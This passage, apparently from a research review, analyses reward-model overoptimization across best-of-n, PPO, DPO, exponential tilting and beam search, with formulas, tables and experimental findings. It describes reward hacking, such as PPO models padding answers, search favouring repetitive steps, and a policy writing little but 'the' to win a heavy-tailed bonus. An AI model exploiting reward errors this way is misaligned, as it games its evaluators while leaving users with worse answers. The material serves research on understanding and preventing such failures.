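
Stiennon and colleagues also ran best-of-n with up to 2,048 candidates, or 6.6 nats. They used it to compare their reward models with ROUGE, an older score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. When they selected by ROUGE, quality peaked with fewer candidates, and people liked the summaries much less than those selected by the reward models.

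In an appendix, the team compares best-of-n and PPO summaries at the same average proxy reward. People judged them to be about equally good, although PPO had moved further from the reference model. Two years later, Gao and colleagues also found the two methods similar, using a gold reward model instead of human judges. However, the team doesn't show its data, and the comparison covers only proxy rewards that best-of-n could reach, which probably excludes the PPO models that went badly wrong.

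In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) found that best-of-n clearly outperformed RL. They taught GPT-3 models to search the web and write answers with references, first by imitating people and then by optimizing a reward model. Human judges preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its ordinary answers 68% of the time, and preferred the RL-trained model's answers 58% of the time. These rates equal leads of about 0.75 and 0.32 points on the reward model's scale. RL therefore gained less than half as much as best-of-64, even though it moved about 12 nats from the starting model and best-of-64 moved only 3.2.

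The team suggests several reasons, two of which concern the task. RL makes only one attempt, while best-of-64 can visit different websites in each of its 64 attempts, and the reward model then chooses among them based on what each one found. RL also needs careful tuning, while best-of-n needs hardly any. Finally, the reward model was trained mostly on outputs from the starting model and best-of-n, which may have made it harder for best-of-n to exploit than for RL.

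That last point may make the comparison unfair, because a shared reward model can be more accurate on one method's outputs than on the other's. But it probably doesn't explain the whole result. Gao and colleagues and Dubois and colleagues also trained their reward models on answers from models that RL had not yet optimized. RL still reached the higher peak in the first study and a higher win rate than best-of-16 in the second. Making many attempts seems especially helpful on the web-browsing task.

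Nakano and colleagues also trained a second reward model on separate comparisons, as a substitute for human evaluation. It predicted human judgements well for best-of-n with up to 64 candidates. The team says, without giving figures, that it predicted well only for models that had not been optimized with RL, which suggests that RL was exploiting errors the two reward models shared.

### Open models and noisy labels

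In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment outside OpenAI with openly available models. Their language model had 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and their gold model was the 7-billion-parameter reward model that Dubois and colleagues had fitted to human choices. They ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, and PPO for 3,000 steps. Both methods reproduced the general pattern of gold reward rising and then falling.

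For best-of-n, though, the fall was hard to see until the team reversed a quarter of the labels. Human annotators disagree about that often, so the noisy labels are arguably more realistic. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) recounts an earlier result from Dubois and colleagues, in which best-of-n got worse beyond 16 candidates when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Gao and colleagues saw a fall even with perfectly consistent labels, but they tested smaller proxies and used up to 60,000 candidates. Whether best-of-n overoptimizes within a practical budget seems to depend heavily on how inaccurate the reward model is.

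The two methods also produced different kinds of bad answers. When Coste and colleagues asked for the airport closest to Seattle, best-of-n gave one garbled sentence that named the right airport but added an irrelevant flight from San Francisco. The PPO model also named the right airport, but then wrote a long paragraph that repeatedly called it a major hub. In the team's other samples, best-of-n answers also stayed fairly short even when they were wrong, while PPO answers were long, apparently because training had reinforced length whatever the content. A reference model rarely writes such a repetitive paragraph, so best-of-n has few chances to select one.

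### Training directly on preferences

Overoptimization in training does not require a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the tilting formula in reverse. If the trained model $\pi$ were the exact solution for some reward, that reward would be $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt. Here $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. The extra term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula compares two answers, so developers can fit the language model itself to human choices by minimizing

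$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. This version of training samples no new answers, so the model cannot search for high-scoring oddities the way PPO does.

Direct alignment algorithms still overoptimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on the Reddit summaries. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven penalty strengths, and GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With weak penalties, the models often peaked after only a quarter of one pass over the data.

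The team attributes this to the data covering only a small share of possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody compares either with C. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. A model that splits its probability between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that returns C almost every time, even if C is a bad answer.

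Model size mattered much more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. The smallest model began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization under IPO. The two results are compatible because the language model also serves as the reward model in these methods, so a larger language model is also a larger reward model, which helped in the 2022 experiment too.

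The RL law fitted the win rates reported by Rafailov and colleagues surprisingly well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about equally well. This makes it doubtful that the logarithm in the RL law is specific to training. It may just be a convenient way to describe a curve that rises and falls slowly.

### The 2026 scaling study

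Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the effect of training data, for which the 2022 experiment had found no clean law. They begin with an idealized model in which the gold rewards of possible answers follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and only a fraction $p$ of all answers are relevant to any one prompt. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ different answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The comparisons reveal nothing about the rest, so no method can do better on average than returning the best relevant answer in the dataset. The highest of $m$ Gaussian draws is, on average, at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the mean. Together with the ceiling that the KL budget $K$ imposes, this gives

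$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

In this model, a KL budget much larger than $\log(pM)$ is useless. For best-of-n, whose KL divergence is close to $\log n - 1$, the largest useful number of candidates grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The bound applies to both training and selection. It limits how much quality can improve but doesn't explain why quality would fall beyond that point.

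The experiment used much newer models than the 2022 experiment. The gold model had 70 billion parameters, the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote the answers. The team trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 test prompts, they drew 8,192 answers. They then tried many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward.

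This peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest proxy with exact labels, that formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Returns to data therefore diminish quickly, with half of the predicted rise between 600 and 300,000 comparisons coming by about 10,000. The fit also makes a threshold near 2,000 comparisons unlikely. Gao and colleagues had reported such a threshold but suspected it was peculiar to their setup.

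The evidence for the square root is much thinner than the evidence for the logarithm. Plain $\log M$ fits almost as well, and slightly better in two cases:

| Proxy and labels | Best-of-n: √log M | Best-of-n: log M | Tilting: √log M | Tilting: log M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, exact | 99.2% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% |
| 0.6B, noisy | 95.1% | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.9% |
| 1.7B, noisy | 96.3% | 95.7% | 95.3% | 94.8% |

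The two formulas are nearly indistinguishable over the range of data sizes in the experiment. As $M$ goes from 600 to 300,000, $\log M$ only goes from 6.4 to 12.6, and its square root is almost a straight line. The best-fitting line is never off by more than about 2% of the total rise. The team's statistical tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger proxies with exact labels, but could not separate the two formulas for the smallest proxy. The theory gives another reason to prefer the square root, but it assumes Gaussian gold rewards, and the rewards were skewed towards low scores in the four prompts the team examined.

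Aouad and colleagues found the same scaling when they replaced best-of-n with exponential tilting, which stands in for KL-penalized RL. But their version of tilting only reweights the 8,192 answers drawn for each prompt. It trains no model and can't return an answer outside that pool. An error the reward model makes on one answer in a million would appear in fewer than 1% of such pools, so the experiment would mostly miss the rare, extreme errors that tilting is more vulnerable to than best-of-n. The team lists training a model against the proxy as future work.

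No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the 2022 comparison with newer models and a trained policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) comes closest, studying reward models that write their verdicts as text. It trains language models against them with an online form of DPO, in which the model being trained writes new answers for the reward model to compare. However, it focuses on how the reward model's capacity affects the trained model rather than on how training compares with best-of-n.

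## Why does true quality peak and then fall?

A method that picks the highest-scoring output tends to pick one whose score is too high. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimates the item's value and so pays too much. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, in which the proxy is true quality plus an error. An output can score highest in a pool because it is good, because the error raises its score, or both. The winner's error is usually larger in a larger pool.

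The winner's curse explains why the proxy reward rises faster than the gold reward, but it doesn't by itself explain why the gold reward falls.

### Errors unrelated to quality

Suppose quality $V$ and error $X$ are independent and follow Gaussian distributions with mean zero. Outputs with a proxy score of $u$ then have an average quality of

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+X=u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_X^2}\,u.$$

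If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, half of every gain in the proxy is a gain in quality. Best-of-16 raises the proxy by 2.5 standard deviations of quality and quality itself by 1.25, and best-of-1,000 raises them by 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between proxy and quality keeps growing, but quality never falls. Exponential tilting converts proxy gains into quality at the same fixed rate. A noisier reward model lowers the rate but can't make it negative.

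The errors don't have to be Gaussian. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers independent errors with light tails, meaning that large errors become rare at least exponentially fast. It proves that if quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit as optimization gets stronger. The proof covers tilting and, under a slightly stricter condition on the tail, selection that accepts any output scoring above a threshold.

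If errors are independent of quality, best-of-n and tilting can't push average quality below the reference model's, whatever the tails look like. This is because a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to pass any score threshold.

### A rare error that always wins

Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exactly right, except that one output in 1,000 has a quality of −3 and always gets the highest score. On random pairs of outputs, this proxy picks the better one 99.8% of the time. Best-of-n returns a flawed output whenever at least one is among the candidates. Writing $m_n$ for the average of the highest of n standard normal draws, the expected quality is

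$$0.999^n\, m_n - 3\,(1-0.999^n).$$

| n | Chance of returning a flawed output | Expected quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.0 |
| 300 | 25.9% | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | −0.7 |

True quality peaks near n = 70. At that point, one more candidate raises the expected quality of the best sound output by about 0.005. But it also has about a one in 1,000 chance of replacing that output with one 5.4 points worse, which lowers expected quality by the same amount. Beyond the peak, the gains from sampling keep shrinking, while each new candidate is as likely to be flawed as the last. By about n = 700, best-of-n is no better than the reference model.

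Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so it gives the same results whether the flawed outputs score 6 or 600. The results of exponential tilting depend heavily on the size of the scores. If the flawed outputs score 6, the average quality of the tilted distribution peaks at about 0.5, a quarter of the peak for best-of-n. If they score 4, which is still higher than almost every sound output, the peak is about 1.0. If they score 600, even the slightest tilting lowers the average. The flawed outputs' weight grows exponentially with their score, so they dominate the distribution long before tilting has improved the rest much.

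This calculation applies to exact tilting. A PPO run might never sample flawed outputs, in which case it can't learn to produce more of them, or it might sample one early and make it common.

### One peak or several

Khalaf and colleagues prove a theorem about the possible shapes of the gold reward curve. They replace each proxy score with its quantile $u$ and describe a method by the density of $u$ among the outputs it returns. Their main assumption is that strengthening the method always moves probability towards higher scores, meaning that for any two settings, the ratio of the stronger setting's density to the weaker one's rises with $u$. For best-of-n with $n_2 > n_1$, this ratio is proportional to $u^{n_2-n_1}$, so the assumption holds. It also holds for exponential tilting and for Best-of-Poisson, their close approximation to tilting. It may not hold for a trained policy, because training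 can change outputs in ways unrelated to their scores.

The theorem shows that the gold reward changes direction at most once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and immediate decline. Only a rise followed by a fall is reward hacking, and its turning point is the hacking threshold. Khalaf and colleagues call a fall followed by a rise reward grokking.

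They state the theorem for any bounded gold reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is correct if its proxy quantile is between 0.5 and 0.95 or above 0.999, and wrong otherwise. The accuracy of best-of-n is then

$$0.95^n - 0.5^n + 1 - 0.999^n.$$

True quality rises from 45% at n = 1 to 76% at n = 4, falls to 9% near n = 80, and climbs back to 63% at n = 1,000. For best-of-n and tilting, the conclusion does hold if average quality, as a function of the proxy quantile, changes direction at most once. That seems a reasonable guess for many reward models, but a developer who finds one peak can't rule out another further on.

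For tilting, there is a simple condition for the peak. If $\lambda = 1/\beta$ is the strength of the tilt, and $r$ and $\hat r$ are the gold and proxy rewards, then

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[r] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\lambda}(r, \hat r).$$

True quality improves as long as higher-scoring outputs are still better on average among those the tilted distribution produces. It peaks when the correlation between score and true quality among those outputs reaches zero. How well the two rewards agree on the reference model's outputs determines only the initial slope. The heavily optimized summaries of Stiennon and colleagues were well past the peak, where the correlation is negative. Khalaf and colleagues derive the same condition for soft best-of-n, which draws from the candidates at random but favours high scores. They use this condition in HedgeTune, a procedure for choosing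 a method's setting.

They also tested how little of the score range has to be wrong for the gold reward to fall. They generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and set the gold reward equal to the proxy, except among the highest-scoring answers, where a higher proxy score meant a lower gold reward. The gold reward under best-of-n and Best-of-Poisson rose and then fell. When only the top 5% of answers were reversed in this way, well-tuned soft best-of-n had a gold reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around 50 candidates onwards.

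### Wrong answers with more variable scores

Even Gaussian errors can cause a decline if their size depends on quality. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, quality is standard normal, and the proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the average. For all other outputs, the proxy adds Gaussian noise with variance 4. The noise averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy is unbiased. Yet outputs that score 2 have an average quality of 0.88, while outputs that score 4 average only 0.29, because nearly all of the latter are outputs of ordinary quality with large positive noise.

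*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses a similar effect for problems with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds when the top-scoring correct answer scores higher than the top-scoring wrong one. If the scores are Gaussian, with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ for correct answers and $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$ for wrong ones, the highest of n draws from either group is roughly $\sqrt{2\log n}$ standard deviations above that group's mean. With enough candidates, the highest score therefore comes from the group with the larger standard deviation, whatever the means.

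Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one more than half the time, which for Gaussian scores means $\mu_c > \mu_w$. If wrong answers also have the more variable scores, accuracy rises at first and eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at around the number of candidates $n^\star$ for which

$$\sqrt{2\log n^\star} = \frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}.$$

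This is a rough estimate of where the two maximum scores cross, and it ignores how many of the answers are correct. It is also very sensitive to the spread of the scores. Suppose the means are one point apart and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.3, $n^\star$ is about 260. If they have a standard deviation of 1.2, $n^\star$ is about 270,000, which is too many samples for the decline to show up in practice. This sensitivity may partly explain why experiments disagree about whether best-of-n overoptimizes within a practical number of samples.

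Yano and colleagues used six recent reward models to score answers to problems in mathematics, formal proofs and programming. They studied 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, a combination that produces a peak. They also show that a large n can be disappointing even when quality doesn't decline. With a perfect checker, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as n grows, but with Gaussian reward scores it shrinks only as a power of n. The analysis covers only best-of-n.

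### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that a KL penalty does not reliably protect against overoptimization if the reward model's errors make the proxy reward heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential, as with large gains and losses in financial markets.

Their proof constructs a policy that exploits the tail. Choose a very high score $t$, and raise the total probability of all outputs scoring above it to $c/t$, for some constant $c$. Because each of these outputs scores at least $t$, the average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more. The KL divergence is approximately

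$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(\hat r>t)},$$

where $P(\hat r>t)$ is the probability that a reference output scores above $t$. With a heavy tail, this shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.

For example, suppose the chance of scoring above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and take $c = 10$. With $t = 1{,}000$, the new policy returns an output scoring above $t$ 1% of the time, compared with one in a billion for the reference model. This adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward and requires 0.15 nats of KL divergence. With $t = 1{,}000{,}000$, the same gain requires 0.0003 nats. If the scores were Gaussian, 0.0003 nats would allow a gain of about 0.02 standard deviations.

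True quality barely changes meanwhile, because if the gold reward has a light tail, a policy with a KL divergence near zero must have nearly the same average quality as the reference model. Some policies therefore have an enormous proxy reward, almost no KL divergence and no real improvement. In the formula for exponential tilting, the constant $Z$ is infinite for every $\beta$, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and the penalized objective has no maximum, however strong the penalty.

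The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect the KL divergence to grow with the reward in most runs. To test whether the failure could happen in practice, they trained a model with 1 billion parameters using PPO. The proxy was an ordinary reward model plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the", and they used an adaptive KL penalty to hold the divergence near a low target. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more often than usual. Later, the model wrote little else, and the proxy reward passed a billion. Kwa and colleagues point out that clipping the reward would have prevented this.

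Heavy-tailed errors also hurt selection. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score threshold eventually brings the average quality of accepted outputs back to the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues confirmed this for best-of-n in simulations with up to 65,536 candidates and errors that usually had half the standard deviation of quality. With Gaussian errors, quality rose throughout. With heavy-tailed errors, quality began to decline at around 100 to 1,000 candidates in five of six cases and much later in the sixth. With errors from the extremely heavy-tailed Lévy distribution, quality never improved noticeably.

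However, selection is much less exposed than training to the far end of the tail. An error on one output in a billion barely affects best-of-16, which can make any output at most 16 times as likely. In the example above, a trained policy could make such outputs 10 million times as likely with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. A KL penalty that keeps a model close to the reference model on average therefore doesn't protect against these errors the way a small n does.

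It isn't clear that real reward models have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, the larger one's scores looked approximately Gaussian. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring of these sequences 1% of the time would need about 13 nats of KL divergence, and its average reward would rise by only about 0.02 points. These models are now old, and a stronger search might have found worse errors.

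Light-tailed errors never make quality fall if they are independent of it, so Kwa and colleagues think overoptimization happens because the errors aren't independent. Outputs that exploit the reward model may have features that people dislike. Padding is a plausible example, since a reward model that favours length makes its largest errors on answers that are worse because they are too long.

### Coverage and regret

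Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, make no assumption about the shape of the errors. They ask how badly best-of-n can do, given the reward model's average error and the reference model's coverage of good outputs. To define coverage, they compare the reference model with some better policy $\pi^*$:

$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\!\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

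If the reference model gives a good answer 1% of the time, and $\pi^*$ gives only those good answers, in the same relative proportions, then $C = 100$. A smaller $C$ means better coverage.

The regret of a method is how far its average gold reward falls short of that of $\pi^*$. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the mean squared difference between the proxy and gold rewards on the reference model's outputs. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then, leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of best-of-n is at most

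$$\frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}.$$

The term $C/n$ covers the risk that the candidates include nothing as good as what $\pi^*$ would return. The term $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ covers the reward model's errors. Since best-of-n makes each output at most n times as likely, the mean squared error on the outputs it returns is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most the square root of that. With $C = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms are:

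| n | Too few good candidates | Reward model errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At n = 10,000, the guarantee is useless because regret can't exceed 1. This is a worst case, and best-of-n does better on many problems. But Huang and colleagues construct problems on which the regret does grow in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. In their experiments on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, with several reference models.

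Huang and colleagues also show that tuning n doesn't fully solve the problem. With the best n, the guaranteed regret shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and on some problems best-of-n can't do better. The theoretical limit for any method is proportional to $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. A reward model with a thousandth of the error would lower the limit by a factor of 1,000, but the regret of best-of-n by a factor of only 100. Exponential tilting can also fail to reach the limit, whatever the penalty strength, so this weakness isn't specific to selection. Huang and colleagues reach the limit with a more pessimistic selection rule. The limit doesn't depend on the amount of computation, so it should apply to a trained policy too, but the analysis doesn't describe what PPO does.

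Best-of-n nearly reaches the limit if $\pi^*$ never makes any output much more than $C$ times as likely as the reference model does. This condition holds in the example with 1% good answers, and more generally when answers are either right or wrong. Even then, the guarantee gets worse if n is too large.

Aminian and colleagues derive a different bound for best-of-n, which uses the reward model's largest error on any output instead of its average error and stays finite however large n becomes. If no score is wrong by more than 0.1, even an unlimited search returns an output within 0.2 of the best one. A large n is therefore dangerous when the reward model is accurate on average but badly wrong on some outputs. Developers can estimate the average error from a sample of the reference model's outputs, but they can't rule out large errors on outputs too rare to appear in the sample.

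### Win rate instead of average reward

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict on best-of-n. They judge a method by its win rate, the probability that its output has a higher gold reward than a fresh one from the reference model, with ties counting half. They also measure the reward model's error differently, as the share $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ of random pairs of reference outputs that the proxy and gold rewards put in a different order. Apart from logarithms, the regret in win rate is then at most

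$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $\mathcal{E}_n$ measures how much of $\pi^*$'s probability exceeds n times the reference model's. They prove that, up to a logarithmic factor, no other method of drawing outputs from the reference model and scoring them has a better worst case than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

The two analyses differ mainly because one measures average reward and the other measures win rate. An answer in the reference model's top 1% already wins at least 99% of comparisons. A one-in-a-million answer can add at most one percentage point, however much better it is, so there is little reason to use the very large n at which reward model errors do the most damage. Huang and colleagues found best-of-n inadequate on problems that depend on rare outputs with much higher rewards, but such outputs hardly affect the win rate.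 When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and average reward are equivalent, and the two analyses agree.

Neither analysis shows that best-of-n is safe at large $n$. The term $n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ grows with $n$, and reward hacking still occurs, as Sriraman and Block confirm. Their optimality result also doesn't extend to RL fine-tuning, which samples from a model that training has already changed.

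Their way of measuring error has practical advantages. Reward models learn from comparisons, and multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which output best-of-n selects. But a low pairwise error does not guarantee high average quality. In the earlier example with one flawed output in 1,000, the win rate peaks at 94% near n = 31 and falls to 37% at n = 1,000. If the flawed outputs had a quality of −30 instead of −3, these win rates would hardly change, but the average quality at n = 100 would drop from 2.0 to −0.6. Win rate is a reasonable measure when a terrible answer does about as much harm as a mediocre one, but it does not reflect most of the damage when a few answers can be disastrous.

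## Does tree search exploit a reward model more than best-of-n?

Best-of-n selects once, among finished answers, while tree search selects after every step, so the winner's curse can occur many times within one answer. Most of the research is on mathematics, where the gold reward is whether the final answer is correct.

On math problems, choosing once among complete solutions is enough to cause overoptimization. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model to solve the grade-school problems in GSM8K, and a second model of the same size, the verifier, to estimate the probability that a solution was correct. They trained the verifier on 100 sampled solutions per problem, labelled only by their final answers, so flawed reasoning that reached the right number counted as correct. On test problems, accuracy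 rose as the verifier chose among more solutions, up to about 400, and then fell. They attribute the fall to incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.

Taking a vote among the highest-scoring solutions worked better than choosing the top one. The best number of solutions to include in the vote was three to five with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200. A large solver with a small verifier also did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. The team suggests that verifiers may rely more on coarse heuristics than on checking the reasoning, which would leave plenty for a stronger optimizer to exploit.

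### How beam search and lookahead search use the scores

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared best-of-n with two kinds of tree search. Their process reward model estimates the chance that the reference model will reach the correct answer if it continues from a given partial solution. With a budget of 64 and four continuations per path, their beam search works like this:

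1. Sample 64 candidates for the first step.
2. Score each candidate with the process reward model and keep the 16 highest.
3. Sample four next steps from each of the 16, which gives 64 candidates again.
4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until the solutions are complete, for at most 40 rounds.
5. Add up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer, and return the answer with the highest total.

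Lookahead search changes only how candidates are scored. The language model generates up to $k$ further steps from each candidate, without randomness, and the process reward model scores the end of that continuation. This should give a better estimate of whether a step leads to a correct answer, but generating the extra steps takes more compute.

Selecting at every step makes tree search a much stronger optimizer than best-of-n for the same amount of sampling. Take the simplest version, which keeps one path and always chooses the best of $m$ next steps. Each choice makes any given step at most $m$ times as likely as it is under the reference model. Over $T$ steps, these factors multiply:

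$$P(\text{search returns } y) \le m^{T}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

With four candidates per step and ten steps, tree search can make a given solution at most $4^{10}$, or about a million, times more likely than it would be in a single sample. Best-of-4 samples about as much text but can make a solution at most four times more likely. The KL divergence of the search can reach 0.64 nats per step, or 6.4 nats in total, and best-of-n would need about 1,600 candidates to match that. Tree search can therefore reach excellent solutions that best-of-4 would almost never sample, but it can reach rare errors in the reward model just as easily.

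Mistakes also accumulate because beam search can't recover a good solution after discarding its first steps. Suppose each round keeps at least one sound path 97% of the time, and the rounds are independent. After ten rounds, a sound path survives 74% of the time, and after 24 rounds only 48%.

### The PaLM 2 experiment

Snell and colleagues tested these methods with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, on 500 questions from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Budgets went up to 256 solutions. All the methods used the same process reward model and the same rule for choosing the final answer. At small budgets, beam search did much better than best-of-n. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, and at large budgets beam search often did worse. Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget.

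The team then sorted the questions into five equal groups by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256, while best-of-n did not. On the third and fourth groups, beam search remained more accurate than best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest group.

Snell and colleagues explain the pattern by how often the language model is right before any search. On easy questions, the reward model mostly judges solutions correctly, so stronger optimization mainly amplifies irrelevant features it has learned to reward. On harder questions, correct solutions are rare among random samples, so the search needs the reward model's scores to find them.

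They also found examples of what the search was exploiting. Some solutions ended in repetitive steps with little information in them, and others were only one or two steps long. The repetitive steps may come from the scoring rule, which took the last step's score as the score of the whole solution, so an extra harmless-looking step could raise the score without improving the mathematics.

Lookahead's poor result is harder to interpret. Snell and colleagues suggest that it did worst because it is the strongest optimizer and so exploits the reward model most. But they also point to the extra compute it uses. With $k = 3$, each candidate takes four times as much, so a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates. A comparison at equal compute can't separate the two explanations.

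Another experiment favours the explanation based on compute. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested an extreme form of lookahead, in which the model finished each partial solution once and the verifier scored the finished version. With the number of candidates fixed, this kept a sound path about 2 to 6 percentage points more often than scoring the unfinished version. Looking ahead therefore seems to improve selection when we ignore the extra compute it uses. However, the test used a different verifier and measured single selections, not final answers.

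### When search discards every sound path

In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues compared beam search with drawing independent solutions from the same model. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and counted a problem as solved if any of the returned solutions was correct. When each method returned one solution, beam search with a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead on GSM8K. When each returned 32, beam search was about 5 points behind on GSM8K and nearly 30 points behind on MATH, even though it sampled roughly eight times as much text.

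The team traced most of these failures to the verifier, which in this analysis was an outcome value model. Such a model learns from final answers to predict whether a partial solution will succeed. In 77% to 89% of the problems that beam search failed to solve, it had generated sound partial solutions at some step, but the verifier ranked all of them too low to keep. A partial solution counted as sound if even one of 4 or 16 random continuations reached the right answer, so some of the discarded ones may have contained mistakes.

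Beam search fell further behind on harder problems, which seems to contradict Snell and colleagues. With DeepSeekMath and the outcome value model, the deficit at 32 solutions was 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and 24 on the hardest. A difference in measures could explain the apparent contradiction. Yu and colleagues measured whether any of the 32 solutions was correct, which is nearly always true on easy problems, so their score could hardly fall there. Snell and colleagues measured whether the solution chosen by the reward model was correct, and a reward model can still choose a wrong one on an easy problem.

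The score also favours independent sampling because it rewards variety and assumes that someone can recognize the correct solution. That assumption is realistic for formal proofs, which a computer can check. The experiment shows that beam search discards good solutions, but not that best-of-n would do better when a learned reward model has to make the final choice.

### How wide should a beam be?

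Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, derive a formula for the largest useful beam. They consider a single selection among $n$ candidates, of which one is correct. Its quality is higher than that of the others by $\Delta$, and the scorer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every candidate. The highest wrong score benefits from being the luckiest of $n-1$ draws, which raises it by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$. The correct candidate gets only one draw. Setting the luck equal to the gap in quality gives the largest useful number of candidates:

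$$\hat n = 1 + \exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

In their beam search, each of $k$ paths gets $k$ continuations, so there are $k^2$ candidates and the largest useful width is $\sqrt{\hat n}$, rounded down.

| Quality gap divided by noise | Largest useful pool | Largest useful width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 |
| 2.33 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 |
| 4 | 2,982 | 54 |

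The formula implies that a modest improvement in the scorer allows a much wider search, but it doesn't give the point at which search starts to do harm. With 16 candidates and a ratio of 2.33, the correct candidate still has the highest score about 70% of the time, compared with a 6% chance of picking it at random. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that wider beams may still help, and they treat their limit as conservative.

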